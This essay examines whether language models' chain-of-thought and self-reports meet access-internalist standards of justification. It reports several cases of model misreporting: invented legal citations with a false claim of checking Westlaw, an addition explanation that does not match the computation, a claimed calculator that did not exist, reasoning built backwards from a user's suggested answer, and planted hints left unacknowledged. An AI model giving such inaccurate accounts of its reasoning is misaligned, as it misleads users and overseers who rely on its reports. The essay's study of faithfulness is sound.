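# Whether Chain-of-Thought and Introspective Reports Give AI Systems Reflective Access to Evidence

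## What access internalism requires and how a language model might meet it

Access internalism is the view in epistemology that what justifies a belief must be available to the believer through reflection. Philosophers developed the view with humans in mind and have debated it mostly through imagined cases. Language models provide a different kind of case. They answer questions, write out reasons for their answers and produce statements about their own internal states, and researchers can compare what a model reports with the computation behind its answer.

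Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of France, and it answers "Paris" without an attached document or a search engine. During training, an algorithm adjusted the model's internal numbers to fit an enormous body of text. The model retained something about France and Paris, which explains why it now writes "Paris" and not "Lyon". Evidence here means whatever bears on whether a proposition is true and counts toward what an agent is justified in believing. The retained item clearly bears on the answer, but it is much harder to say whether it counts toward what the model is justified in believing.

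Carrying information is not enough to show that a language model has beliefs. A reader can learn from a dictionary or from animal tracks in the snow, but *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that it would be odd to credit the dictionary with knowledge or the snow with beliefs about wildlife. A belief requires an internal state of believing, and philosophers dispute whether models have any such states. The question about evidence arises only if they do, or if they have states enough like beliefs for talk of justification to apply. Someone who doubts this can still ask whether a model, if it had beliefs, would have the access to their grounds that internalists require.

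The Paris case is also harder than cases in which someone hands the model its evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats evidence as text supplied with the question and measures how a model's confidence and accuracy change with that text. Both were high when the text was true and relevant and fell when it was irrelevant, while conflicting text led to inconsistent responses. Everyone can see the evidence in that study. In the Paris case, nobody gave the model a passage about Paris, so any ground for its answer lies among its stored numbers, which the user cannot read and, seemingly, the model cannot read either.

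### Having good reasons and using them

The word "justified" has two meanings. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, the philosopher John Turri imagines two jurors who have followed the same trial closely and have the same good reasons to think the defendant guilty. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Both jurors have propositional justification, meaning that they have good grounds for the belief. Only Miss Knowit has doxastic justification, because she bases her belief on those grounds. The basis of a belief is the ground on which someone actually holds it, as opposed to a ground she could offer for it.

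Turri thinks a belief can be based on good reasons and still be unjustified, because it also matters how the thinker uses those reasons. A third juror, Miss Improper, bases her belief that the defendant is guilty on his motive, his earlier threat, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, but she takes these to point to guilt because of a tea-leaf reading. Mr Lacy knows two premises that entail that the Spurs will win, but he infers this from them by a rule that would permit any conclusion. Turri also reverses the usual order of explanation, which not everyone accepts. On his view, a person has propositional justification because she has some way of forming the belief that would make it doxastically justified.

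The gap between having grounds and using them is a practical problem for language models, because a model can have excellent grounds for an answer in its context and still base the answer on something else. When a correct answer follows a good argument, we therefore can't conclude that the argument produced the answer.

### Access internalism and its rivals

In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) distinguish two views that had both been called "internalism". Access internalism, which they call accessibilism, makes justification depend on things to which the believer has some special access. Mentalism, the view they defend, makes it depend only on the believer's mental states, whether or not the believer can access them. Its main consequence is that two people who are alike in every mental respect are alike in what they are justified in believing. In one of their examples, Bob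 and Ray are in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, and both believe from yesterday's forecast that the day is very warm. Bob steps outside and feels the heat. His belief is now better justified than Ray's, which they explain by the change in Bob's mental states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* defines access internalism in the same form. If two thinkers differ in what they have justification to believe, they must differ in what they have access to. Externalism denies that justification depends wholly on internal factors of either sort. An externalist can hold that it depends on facts the believer cannot access, such as the reliability of the process that formed the belief. Laurence BonJour's imagined clairvoyant, who is reliably right about the President's whereabouts but has no idea why, is the standard case against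 the view that reliability is enough for justification.

A reliabilist externalist would count the model as justified in saying that Paris is the capital of France if training gave it a reliable disposition to get capitals right. A mentalist has to decide whether the retained information is a mental state of the model or merely part of its machinery. An access internalist asks whether the model can access that information by reflecting.

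Mentalism and access internalism rarely imply different verdicts about human beings. Feldman and Conee suspect that philosophers conflated the two because they assumed that people have special access to mental items, and to roughly all the mental items that matter. That assumption may not hold for language models, since a model could have a state that represents something and shapes its answers but never appears in its reports. A mentalist could count such a state towards the model's justification, but an access internalist could not.

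### Access to grounds and access to justification

William Alston and Declan Smithies give the two most useful accounts of how much the believer must have access to, and their accounts differ widely.

Alston (1988), in *An Internalist Externalism*, holds that a belief is justified when it rests on an adequate ground. He uses "ground" to mean those features of a psychological input, either another belief or an experience, that the belief-forming process actually took account of. Two people with matching visual experiences of a collie may both believe that a collie is in the room, but their grounds differ if one recognises it by distinctively collie features and the other would call any largish dog a collie. A ground is adequate if it makes the belief objectively very likely to be true.

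Alston requires that a subject have access to the ground of a belief, but not to whether that ground is adequate. The ground must be the sort of thing that is "fairly directly accessible" to the subject on reflection, a phrase he deliberately leaves loose. Carl Ginet had set a stricter requirement, that the subject be able to know every fact that makes up the justification through clear-headed reflection alone. Alston objects that people recognise a face from cues they cannot specify however hard they think. His own condition requires only that people can usually access grounds of that type, even if repression or overload blocks access to a particular one.

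He explains the requirement by appeal to the practice of challenging and defending beliefs, in which a person can cite only what she can ascertain. But he sees no reason to require that she also be able to show that her ground is a good one. Small children cannot ask whether their grounds are good, and most adults, asked why a given authority deserves trust, could not assemble the evidence. Requiring her to actually have a justified belief that her ground is adequate would be even worse, because that belief would need its own justified belief about adequacy, and so on endlessly.

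The clause about kinds is hard to apply to a language model. Alston measures accessibility by what human subjects can normally do, and he uses this standard to exclude physiological brain states, which reflection cannot reveal. A model's internal values can be described as resembling either beliefs or brain states, and there is no settled norm for what models can access. An experiment showing that models regularly report some kind of internal state would help establish one.

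Smithies, in *Why Justification Matters*, thinks that access to grounds alone is an unstable stopping point. Suppose a person can always tell which experiences she is having but never which beliefs they support. She is then in no position to bring her beliefs into line with her justification, and her beliefs could not survive proper criticism. (The example is Alston's own, from another discussion.) What must be accessible, according to Smithies, is the fact that one has justification. Write J for "one has justification to believe that". His two conditions hold for every proposition p:

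Positive accessibility: Jp if and only if JJp.

Negative accessibility: not-Jp if and only if J(not-Jp).

A thinker has justification to believe something exactly when she has justification to believe that she has that justification, and she lacks it exactly when she has justification to believe that she lacks it.

Smithies argues for the positive condition by appeal to what he calls ideal critical reflection, in which a thinker works out what she has justification to believe and adjusts her beliefs to match. He proposes that to have justification for p is to be such that one would believe p after this reflection. One would believe p after it just when one has justification to believe that one has justification for p, so Jp holds just when JJp does. For the negative condition, Smithies also assumes that exactly one of belief, disbelief and suspended judgement is justified for every proposition.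 Someone who lacks justification to believe p therefore has justification to disbelieve it or suspend judgement. By the reasoning for the positive condition, she has justification to believe that she has this justification, and so to believe that she lacks justification for p.

Alston had considered a requirement close to the positive condition: the subject must have adequate grounds for judging her grounds adequate, whether or not she could ever form that judgement. He doubted that ordinary perceivers meet it. When he looked at a maple tree by his window, he did not think he had stored enough observations to support the claim that visual experience is a good guide to such things. Alston and Smithies disagree about what justification is, so learning more about human or artificial memory will not resolve their dispute. For Alston, justification must make truth likely, so second-level justification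 requires evidence that grounds of this sort usually lead to true beliefs. Smithies does not require this, and he accepts that ideal reflection could make a thinker less reliable in an unfavourable world.

Smithies's conditions define access in terms of higher-order justification and don't mention ability. He argues that what a thinker is capable of believing doesn't limit what she has justification to believe. Drugs or brainwashing may leave someone unable to accept what her evidence supports, which excuses her but doesn't change what the evidence supports. Infants and animals can have justified beliefs even though they cannot reflect at all. So neither a model's failure to report its grounds nor a fluent report of them settles whether it meets Smithies's conditions. Because experiments measure ability, they bear directly on Alston's condition, but they bear on Smithies's only with a further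 argument about what the model's total state of information supports.

Smithies (2019) also argues, in *The epistemic role of consciousness*, that unconscious beings cannot form justified beliefs. On that view, a model without consciousness could not form them, whatever access it had to its evidence. But the two accessibility conditions do not mention consciousness, so one can ask whether a model would satisfy them while setting aside the rest of his theory.

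### What counts as reflection

Internalists use the phrase "on reflection" as if its meaning were obvious. It is usually taken to cover introspection, memory and reasoning. Carmichael's *A New Problem for Internalism* gives a narrower definition, on which a person knows something by reflection if she knows it either a priori (independently of experience) or by introspection. This definition leaves out memory, which would be a serious loss for a model, since most of the information it can draw on is stored.

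Reflection excludes new observation of the world and the reports of other people. Alston also excludes lengthy research and experiment. These sources are excluded even when they provide facts about oneself. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Introspection*, notes that a person can learn about her own mind by reading psychology texts, watching her face in a mirror or examining a readout of her brain activity, but that anyone else could use these methods too. Introspection is supposed to be a way of learning about her mind that only she can use.

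By this standard, a model that runs a web search is observing. So is a model whose user has pasted in a researcher's analysis of its internal values, even if the analysis is entirely accurate. Text that the model itself wrote a moment ago is harder to classify. A model that writes out the steps of a sum and then uses the intermediate results resembles a person holding those steps in her head. But any reader can follow the written steps, and the model takes them in through the same channel as the user's words. A person who consults her own notebook is in a similar position, and epistemologists would not all classify her the same way. It is sensible to count the model's own working as reflection while it is solving the problem, though other people can watch this kind of reflection.

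### How a language model stores and processes information

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which text passes through a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer then does two things. In its attention step, every position in the text draws in information from the positions before it. The layer computes a query for the current position and a key and a value for each earlier one, compares the query with the keys, and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match. In the feed-forward step, the layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector, so that if h is the vector entering a layer at some position, the vector leaving it is

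h′ = h + a + m

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the feed-forward step. An early layer's work can thus remain available higher up.

At the top of the stack the model turns the vector at the last position into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The software samples a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. Producing a paragraph takes several hundred rounds.

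What a language model "knows" could be held in its weights, its activations or its context. The weights are numbers, fixed by training, that determine how each layer transforms its input. The activations are the vectors and other temporary values that the model computes while it processes a particular text. The context is the text the model can read at that moment, which includes the prompt and everything it has written so far. The weights hold the connection between France and Paris, though not as a sentence. When the model is asked for the capital of France, its layers turn the tokens of the question into activations that give "Paris" a high score. The model computes with its weights but has no operation for looking through them, so stored information comes out only when some text triggers the right computation.

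A language model carries more from one token to the next than the text itself. Through attention, a later position draws on values that the same layer computed at earlier positions. When a model comments on an answer it has just given, the computation producing the comment can therefore draw on the activations that led to the answer. However, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result that first appears in a high layer cannot enter the lower layers at a later position unless the model writes it out as a token, which is then processed from the first layer up.

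Training also shapes what a model will write about itself. Jennifer Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, explains that developers first train a model to predict text and then have people choose between its outputs, and that people tend to prefer specific, confident answers. She describes a result of this in an American court case. In 2023 a lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for precedents, and it invented several. When he asked whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, it replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in legal databases such as Westlaw. It had no access to Westlaw. This is confabulation, a sincere-sounding account of one's own states or reasons that does not draw on them. The systems of 2023 are old now, but the pressure Nagel describes comes from how people train models, not from a weakness in one particular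 model.

### Three channels for reflection

A model has three candidates for reflective access, and they line up roughly with reasoning, memory and introspection.

The first is its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before a final answer. Writing out these steps can help a model reach the right answer. Nagel gave GPT-4, then a leading model, a problem about ordering pizzas for a basketball tournament. It wrote out the steps and got the right answer, 39. When she asked how it had arrived there, its account matched those steps. She then made it answer in one short sentence. It said 61, and its explanation arrived at 41 and then 64 without showing where 61 had come from. In the first run, the model could consult the steps because they were in its context. Nagel takes its explanation in that run to be more than confabulation, provided the written steps were needed for the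 right answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the behaviour, and a test of faithfulness has to check whether Nagel's condition holds.

Self-querying is the nearest thing a model has to searching its memory. The model asks itself questions, or answers questions from others, and so brings stored information from its weights into its context. Human recollection also needs cues, so dependence on a question is not in itself an objection, but a question that supplies part of the answer may be.

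The third channel is direct report, in which the model states what it is representing, what it prefers or what it would do, and an experimenter checks the statement against a measurement. Philosophers disagree about what success would show. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue that language models may have genuine introspective abilities and might even introspect better than people. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, criticises the "lightweight" account, on which a system introspects whenever it represents its own mental states in a way that lets them guide its behaviour, for leaving out what she considers essential. The lightweight account may still be useful to the access internalist, because a state that is available to guide behaviour is at least a candidate for something the model could cite.

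### Four questions to put to the cases

The disagreements among these philosophers suggest a test for language models, although none of them wrote one. Each disagreement is about something that an experiment could show to be present or missing. The working test has four parts.

Reach: can the model report the item? This is Alston's demand that grounds be accessible, stated as an ability that someone could measure.

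The question of basis is whether the report names what the belief rests on. It comes from the difference between Miss Knowit and Miss Not, and it is the hardest of the four questions to test, partly because philosophers disagree about what it is for a belief to rest on a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* reports that most accounts are causal. On Kevin McCain's account, a belief rests on the reasons that directly cause it and would be enough to sustain it if its other direct causes were switched off. Experimenters can switch off causes in this way in a model. But causing a belief is not enough to make something a reason for it. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, someone is so rattled at seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing her is among the causes of his belief that his leg hurts, but it is no part of his reason for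 the belief.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists a rival account that identifies the basis of a belief by the reasons subjects would give if asked. Applied to a model, it would count almost any fluent explanation as the true basis of an answer, which is hard to accept after ChatGPT's answers about *Varghese*. The causal accounts are the better guide here, subject to Plantinga's warning.

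The support condition is that the model grasps that an item of evidence supports the belief or, in Smithies's terms, that it has justification to believe that it has justification. Feldman and Conee reject this as a general requirement, since having the right evidence can be enough. But they allow that information about the link between evidence and belief sometimes matters. For example, if an expert and a novice get the same look at a woodpecker, only the expert is justified in believing that it is one, because she knows what woodpeckers look like. A model that cites a fact with no sign of registering why it is relevant may be in the novice's position.

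The word "reflection" raises a question about route, namely whether a report comes from inside the model. A model's true statement about itself shows little if an outsider with the same public evidence could have written it. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* builds this idea into a definition: a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model that has the first one's training data does not. The definition is meant to capture what is traditionally called privileged access. It may be too strict, since a person may introspect something that a clever friend could also have guessed, but it rules out reports that a model could have assembled from what people generally write about minds or chatbots.

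The theories differ in how much of this they need.

| View | Reach | Basis | Support | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alston: access to grounds | Yes, for grounds of that kind | Yes, the accessible item must be the actual ground | No | Yes |
| Smithies: access to justification | No ability needed | No | Yes, as higher-order justification | Yes |
| BonJour: a justified belief about one's justification | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an actual belief | Yes |
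| Feldman and Conee: mentalism | No | A basis, but no report of it | Sometimes | No |
| Reliabilist externalism | No | No report needed | No | No |

The surprising entry is the "No" for Smithies under basis. He restricts his conditions to propositional justification because, as he explains in a note, a subject cannot always access what a belief rests on. A demon could change the basis of a belief without the believer noticing, and she would still have all the justification she had before. An experiment in which a model misstates the source of its answer therefore does not count against Smithies's version of internalism, though it does count against Alston's and any other version that requires the believer to know why she believes what she does.

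Suppose the user asks the model how it knows that Paris is the capital of France, and it replies that Paris is the seat of the French government and that this is common knowledge. The model can report the fact that Paris is the capital, but repeating a belief does not defend it. The trace stored in the weights is a better candidate for the belief's ground, but the model cannot read that trace. It also has no general record of the documents from which it learned the fact. "Common knowledge" is a respectable reason, and the model may well have information that supports it, so it may count as support for the belief. But nothing yet shows that the model based its answer about the capital on that reason, and a person could have given the same explanation without looking inside the model.

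## Arithmetic worked out in text and arithmetic done internally

The Paris case is hard to settle because nobody observed the computation that produced the answer. For small sums, researchers have traced parts of the computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, and compared their findings with the model's own account.

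The individual units of a model are hard to interpret because each contributes to many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influenced one another in producing the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, they suppressed or swapped features in the real model and checked whether the output changed as they expected from the graph. The method gave them a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their results show that certain mechanisms exist in one model, but not how common those mechanisms are.

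### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by running two computations in parallel, rather than working column by column. One estimates the size of the total. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The other computation finds the last digit. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, and a "lookup" feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

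The researchers then asked the model for the sum in a conversation and followed up by asking how it got the answer. It said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before. The model's account is partly right, since it did look up the result of adding a 6 and a 9. But the graph shows it roughly estimating the total instead of carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

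Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and to do sums through whatever weight adjustments produced correct totals, so nothing required the explanation to match the method.

There is good evidence that the lookup feature affects the model's output. The same feature is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared around 1960, and it helps the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

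### Access to a method and access to a reason

An access internalist can reply that the model did not need to pass this test. Internalism concerns whether a believer can access the grounds of a belief, not whether she can describe the process that formed it. Someone who cannot say how her visual system computes depth may still have an excellent reason to believe that the cup is nearer than the plate. Alston made much the same point about recognising faces. In *Access Internalism and the Extended Mind*, Smithies restricts the word "cognition" to states and processes that can be justified or unjustified. He excludes "subdoxastic" ones, which are below the level of belief and figure only in computational explanations of the mind.

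Another of the Anthropic examples fits this reply well. The researchers described a woman who was thirty weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and they asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances" and added that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile-duct disorders it had also been representing. So the model's rationale named a consideration that its answer did depend on, although it didn't describe the features involved. A textbook would have suggested the same rationale, so the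 case doesn't show that the model found it by introspection.

The sum is a harder case for the internalist, because it is difficult to find any ground for the answer apart from the method. The two numbers in the question do not support 95 until someone adds them. The argument about carrying the 1 does support it, and the model can produce that argument on request, but nothing in the graph indicates that the answer was based on it. The model is then like Turri's Miss Not, who has good reasons for her verdict but reaches it some other way. A person who answers a sum instantly might instead say that she is usually right about such things. Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't say this, and nothing suggests that its answer depended on a view about its own record.

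The remaining candidates for grounds are the internal results, "near 92" and "ends in 5". They fit Alston's definition of a ground rather well, since the process took account of them and anyone told both could work out the total. If they are grounds, the model did not report them when asked. If they are only part of the process, the answer seems to have had no ground when the model gave it, except perhaps an inclination to say 95. Either way, the model fails Alston's requirement in this instance, even when process and grounds are distinguished. One failure isn't decisive, because Alston requires only that subjects can usually access grounds of the relevant kind. Smithies's version is easier to satisfy, because the carrying argument is available to reasoning alone. The model could therefore have justification to believe that the sum is 95 whatever produced its answer.

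The false explanation may also be useful afterwards. Once the model has written out the columns, they are part of its context, and a later answer to the same question can draw on them. Similarly, someone who blurts out a total and then confirms it on paper has a better reason to believe it, even if she misremembers how she first arrived at it.

### Three written calculations

The model explained its addition only after answering. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it is more likely to contain the answer's real basis. Lindsey and colleagues examined three short chains of thought that all looked like ordinary working, and found that the text related differently to the model's computation in each.

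In one problem the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did find the square root of 64 and use the result. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, but it had none. The graph contained no trace of a real calculation, so the model was apparently guessing. The researchers call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, making up an answer without regard for the truth. They allow that their method could have missed something, such as a bias towards values that cosines often take.

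In the remaining problem the model needed the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Because the next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. A reader would think the cosine supported the answer, but the model had derived the cosine from the suggested answer. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested number, the written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. In the square-root problem, by contrast, the model found that the root of 64 was 8 whatever the user suggested.

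The user's figure was some evidence, since people who work a problem out by hand are often right. The model had that figure in its context and could have written, modestly but accurately, that it was unable to compute the cosine and was relying on the user's answer. Models leave out this kind of information in other cases too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models given planted hints used them but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

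### When the working has to be written down

The case that chain of thought provides access is strongest for problems too long for the model to solve internally. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that written reasoning lets models solve a larger class of problems, including some that require steps in sequence and that a single pass through the layers cannot complete.

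Suppose a model has to multiply 347 by 86 and cannot do it in one pass. It writes that 347 × 80 is 27,760 and 347 × 6 is 2,082, and adds them to get 29,842. If someone asks why it believes the product is 29,842, it can cite the two partial products, which are still in its context. It can also redo either one and catch a slip. If the last line depended on the two before it, the grounds the model cites are its real ones. This is a much better position than it was in with 36 + 59. The smallest steps remain obscure, since the model may get 347 × 6 by a method as odd as the one it uses for adding. But most people cannot say how they get 6 × 7 either, and few internalists would conclude that nobody is justified in believing the result of a long multiplication.

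All of this depends on the proviso, which resembles Nagel's condition that the model must have needed its written steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether models need these steps by cutting their reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it, then checking whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is missing, the model probably didn't need it. The model relied heavily on its written reasoning in some tasks and largely ignored it in others. Larger models relied on it less on most of the tasks, perhaps because they could do more of the reasoning internally.

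Those models are old, and developers now train their leading models specifically to reason in text before they answer. Millière and Buckner describe work from 2025 that gives reason to doubt that this training connects the answer more closely to the reasoning. Kambhampati, Stechly and their colleagues found that the content and logical validity of a written trace can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Models could even perform better after training on traces that were invalid or nonsensical.

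Despite these findings, some answers may still depend on their written premises. A weak correlation across many problems is compatible with strong dependence in some of them, and a model trained on nonsense may use its text differently from one trained on sound working. But if nonsense can help, then the fact that a model does better when it writes out its reasoning does not show that the sentences it writes are its reasons.

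The cosine example also shows a gap in the truncation test. If someone deleted the line giving the cosine as 0.8, or changed it to 0.4, the model's final answer might well change, and the reasoning would then pass the test as genuine even though the model got that line from the suggested answer. A written step is a real ground only if the conclusion depends on it and the step did not come from a conclusion the model had already adopted. Changing the suggested answer, as the Anthropic researchers did, checks the second condition. A convincing test would check both on the same problem.

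### Reading one's own working

Even when an answer depends on its written steps, the model has to read those steps to use them. Its access to them might therefore be a kind of observation, which internalists exclude. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a model can introspect by reading what it has written. On their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report.

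Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the definition with two requests to Google's Gemini models. Asked to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote, among other things, that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan attribute the description to imitation of what human writers say. The second request concerned temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The software divides each possible token's score by the temperature T before converting the scores into probabilities, so raising T shifts probability from the top-scoring tokens to the others. The model does not receive T as an input. When asked to estimate its temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro usually answered that it had none. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high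 or low. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5 it wrote a line about hordes stampeding for love "hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

Comșa and Shanahan count these answers as a minimal kind of introspection, because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the report. They offer the answers as illustrations and say that the model was not always right. They add that a model could do this reasoning in a hidden chain of thought, which would resemble the inner monologue in which people report reflecting on their own states.

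An obvious objection is that anyone could have read the sentence about the hordes and guessed that the temperature was high. Hiding the text from the user wouldn't help, because the model would still get its information from the text. But Comșa and Shanahan do not claim that introspection is private or immediate. They follow philosophers who think that people know their own minds largely by applying to themselves the methods they use to understand others. Other researchers on introspection in models set a stricter standard and exclude reports that depend on the model reading its own output.

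They also consider the objection that one model can take over another's transcript and carry on as if it had written the whole thing, which makes it unclear whose states a later report describes. They respond by asking for the text and the report within a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity. This reduces the problem, but software could still swap models halfway through a response. The problem matters less for arithmetic than for temperature, because a model that takes over someone else's multiplication can use the partial products as grounds for the total without having produced them.

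### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe a man in a similar position, whose case philosophers have debated for decades. Inga and Otto both want to see an exhibition at a museum on 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They rely on the parity principle that we should count a process outside the head as cognitive if we would count it as cognitive inside the head. They also require that Otto consult the notebook routinely, have easy access to it, automatically endorse its contents and have consciously endorsed the entry in the past.

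A model's own written working meets the first three conditions fairly well during a conversation, since the model can use that text when generating every new token. The conscious endorsement condition is a problem, but Smithies notes that it is controversial and suggests replacing it with a causal condition that the information is typically stored whenever the subject endorses it. The context also contains the user's words, which a model should not endorse automatically, though the cosine example suggests that it sometimes does.

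Smithies denies that the entries in Otto's notebook are his beliefs. He argues that beliefs can justify other beliefs and that, if access internalism is true, whatever justifies a belief must be accessible through introspection. Otto finds out what his notebook says by perception. Brie Gertler had made a similar objection, that a friend could read the notebook just as Otto does. Smithies thinks her objection needs more argument, because the friend has to infer that the notebook plays a special role in Otto's life and Otto doesn't.

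Smithies's own argument compares two mistakes. If Otto misreads "53rd" as "51st", he has made a perceptual error but has not been irrational. If Inga has the address in memory and fails to retrieve it, she may conclude that she lacks a belief she in fact has, which is a failure of rationality. Smithies takes this to show that introspection differs from perception even when the two are equally reliable.

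It isn't obvious whether a model reading its own written arithmetic is more like Inga consulting her memory or Otto consulting his notebook. The model gets back exactly the tokens it wrote, so no digit can be blurred in the reading. If it writes 2,082 and then continues with 2,028, the slip looks more like Inga's than Otto's. But when experimenters insert a false line into its reasoning, as Lanham and her colleagues did, the model is more like Otto after someone has tampered with his notebook. Clark and Chalmers would add that Inga's memory can be tampered with too, since a surgeon could alter her brain.

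Carter and Palermos, in *Active Externalism and Epistemic Internalism*, think that an access internalist can accept Otto's notebook. They compare him with Otto*, who has the same appointment written down but has only just started to use a notebook. One might object that before either man looks in his notebook, both can access the same things by reflection, yet Otto is better justified, which would refute access internalism. Carter and Palermos reply that this objection presupposes that reflection happens inside the head. If Otto's memory extends to the notebook, his reflection may too, and then the two men differ in what they can access. They also doubt that Otto is better justified before he has looked anything up. They admit that reflection outside the head is an odd idea, but they think it conflicts with individualism, the assumption that everything relevant lies within the organism, and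 not with internalism.

Their reply shows only that the two views are consistent, not that Otto's reading is reflection. Still, the case is stronger for the model than for Otto. The model has no bodily boundary between remembering and looking, and for many problems it can hold an intermediate result for further use only in its written working. This supports treating the working as something like memory when asking whether the model can access its grounds, even though people can read it too.

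### What a written "therefore" shows

A model's conclusion might depend on premises it has access to without the model grasping that they support the conclusion. Boghossian (2012) argues in *What is inference?* that a transition without this grasp would not be inference. His "taking condition" requires someone who infers to take her premises to support her conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. He imagines a depressive for whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly and directly causes the thought that there is much suffering in the world. The man isn't inferring the second thought from the first, and Boghossian thinks this is because he isn't trying to work out what follows from what. The condition would also explain why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The axioms entail it, but an ordinary person cannot take them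 to support it without going through a proof.

It is hard to say what taking premises to support a conclusion involves. If it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, children may lack the concepts for it, yet a child who sees a friend's bicycle against a tree can reason that the friend must be hiding somewhere else. If that belief is a further premise, the thinker must also take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on without end. Boghossian considers whether taking is a matter of following a rule, but applying a rule seems to involve working out what the rule requires in the present case, which is another inference.

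McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, conclude that we should drop the taking condition. One of the main considerations in its favour is that it would be very strange to say "p, so q; but p does not support q". They accept this, but think a weaker principle explains the strangeness just as well: a person who infers q from p must not believe that p fails to support q, but need not have any view on whether it does. Wright (2012) also recommends dropping the condition, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. Even Boghossian, in later work, says that quick and effortless inferences seem to involve no taking state.

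Boghossian gives a good reason not to accept at face value a model's written "therefore", which appears to indicate that the model takes its premises to support its conclusion. He objects to the view that a thinker's reasons are whatever she would cite if asked. Citing a reason may be good evidence that it was her reason, he argues, but cannot make it so, because a reason must have helped to cause the belief. The same holds for a written "therefore". In the cosine problem, the model constructed its argument backwards, but it could still have written "therefore" in the right place, before its final answer.

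A model might achieve a more modest form of taking. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold in *Inferential transitions* that a thinker implicitly takes her premises to support her conclusion when a rule built into her cognitive system guides the step between them. Explicit taking also requires a disposition to endorse the step. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that bears on the implicit kind. Researchers trained a transformer on small programs in which one variable gets its value from another, and it developed a general mechanism for following the chain whatever the variables and values were. Language models trained on ordinary text can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but their knowledge of the world can override it when a valid conclusion is hard to believe.

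When a model writes "therefore" in a valid argument with a familiar conclusion, that is very weak evidence that it followed the rule, because it might have written the same conclusion anyway. A better test would keep the form of the argument, replace its content with something unfamiliar or implausible, and check whether the conclusion changes as the rule requires. Success would be evidence of implicit taking, and a model that could also explain and defend the step would have some claim to explicit taking, though Alston requires neither.

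Boghossian sets a higher standard for full rationality, which requires a self-aware process with "no blind spots in it" to check conclusions that simply come to mind. A model that goes back over its multiplication and checks whether each line follows from the earlier ones does something similar. But the check is itself a computation, and the model has no more access to the check's smallest steps than it had to the steps that added 36 and 59. It could write out a check of the check, but that leads to the same regress that the taking condition faces. At some point any reasoner has to move from premises to conclusion without a further argument that the move is a good one.

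## Written reasoning that omits the hint behind an answer

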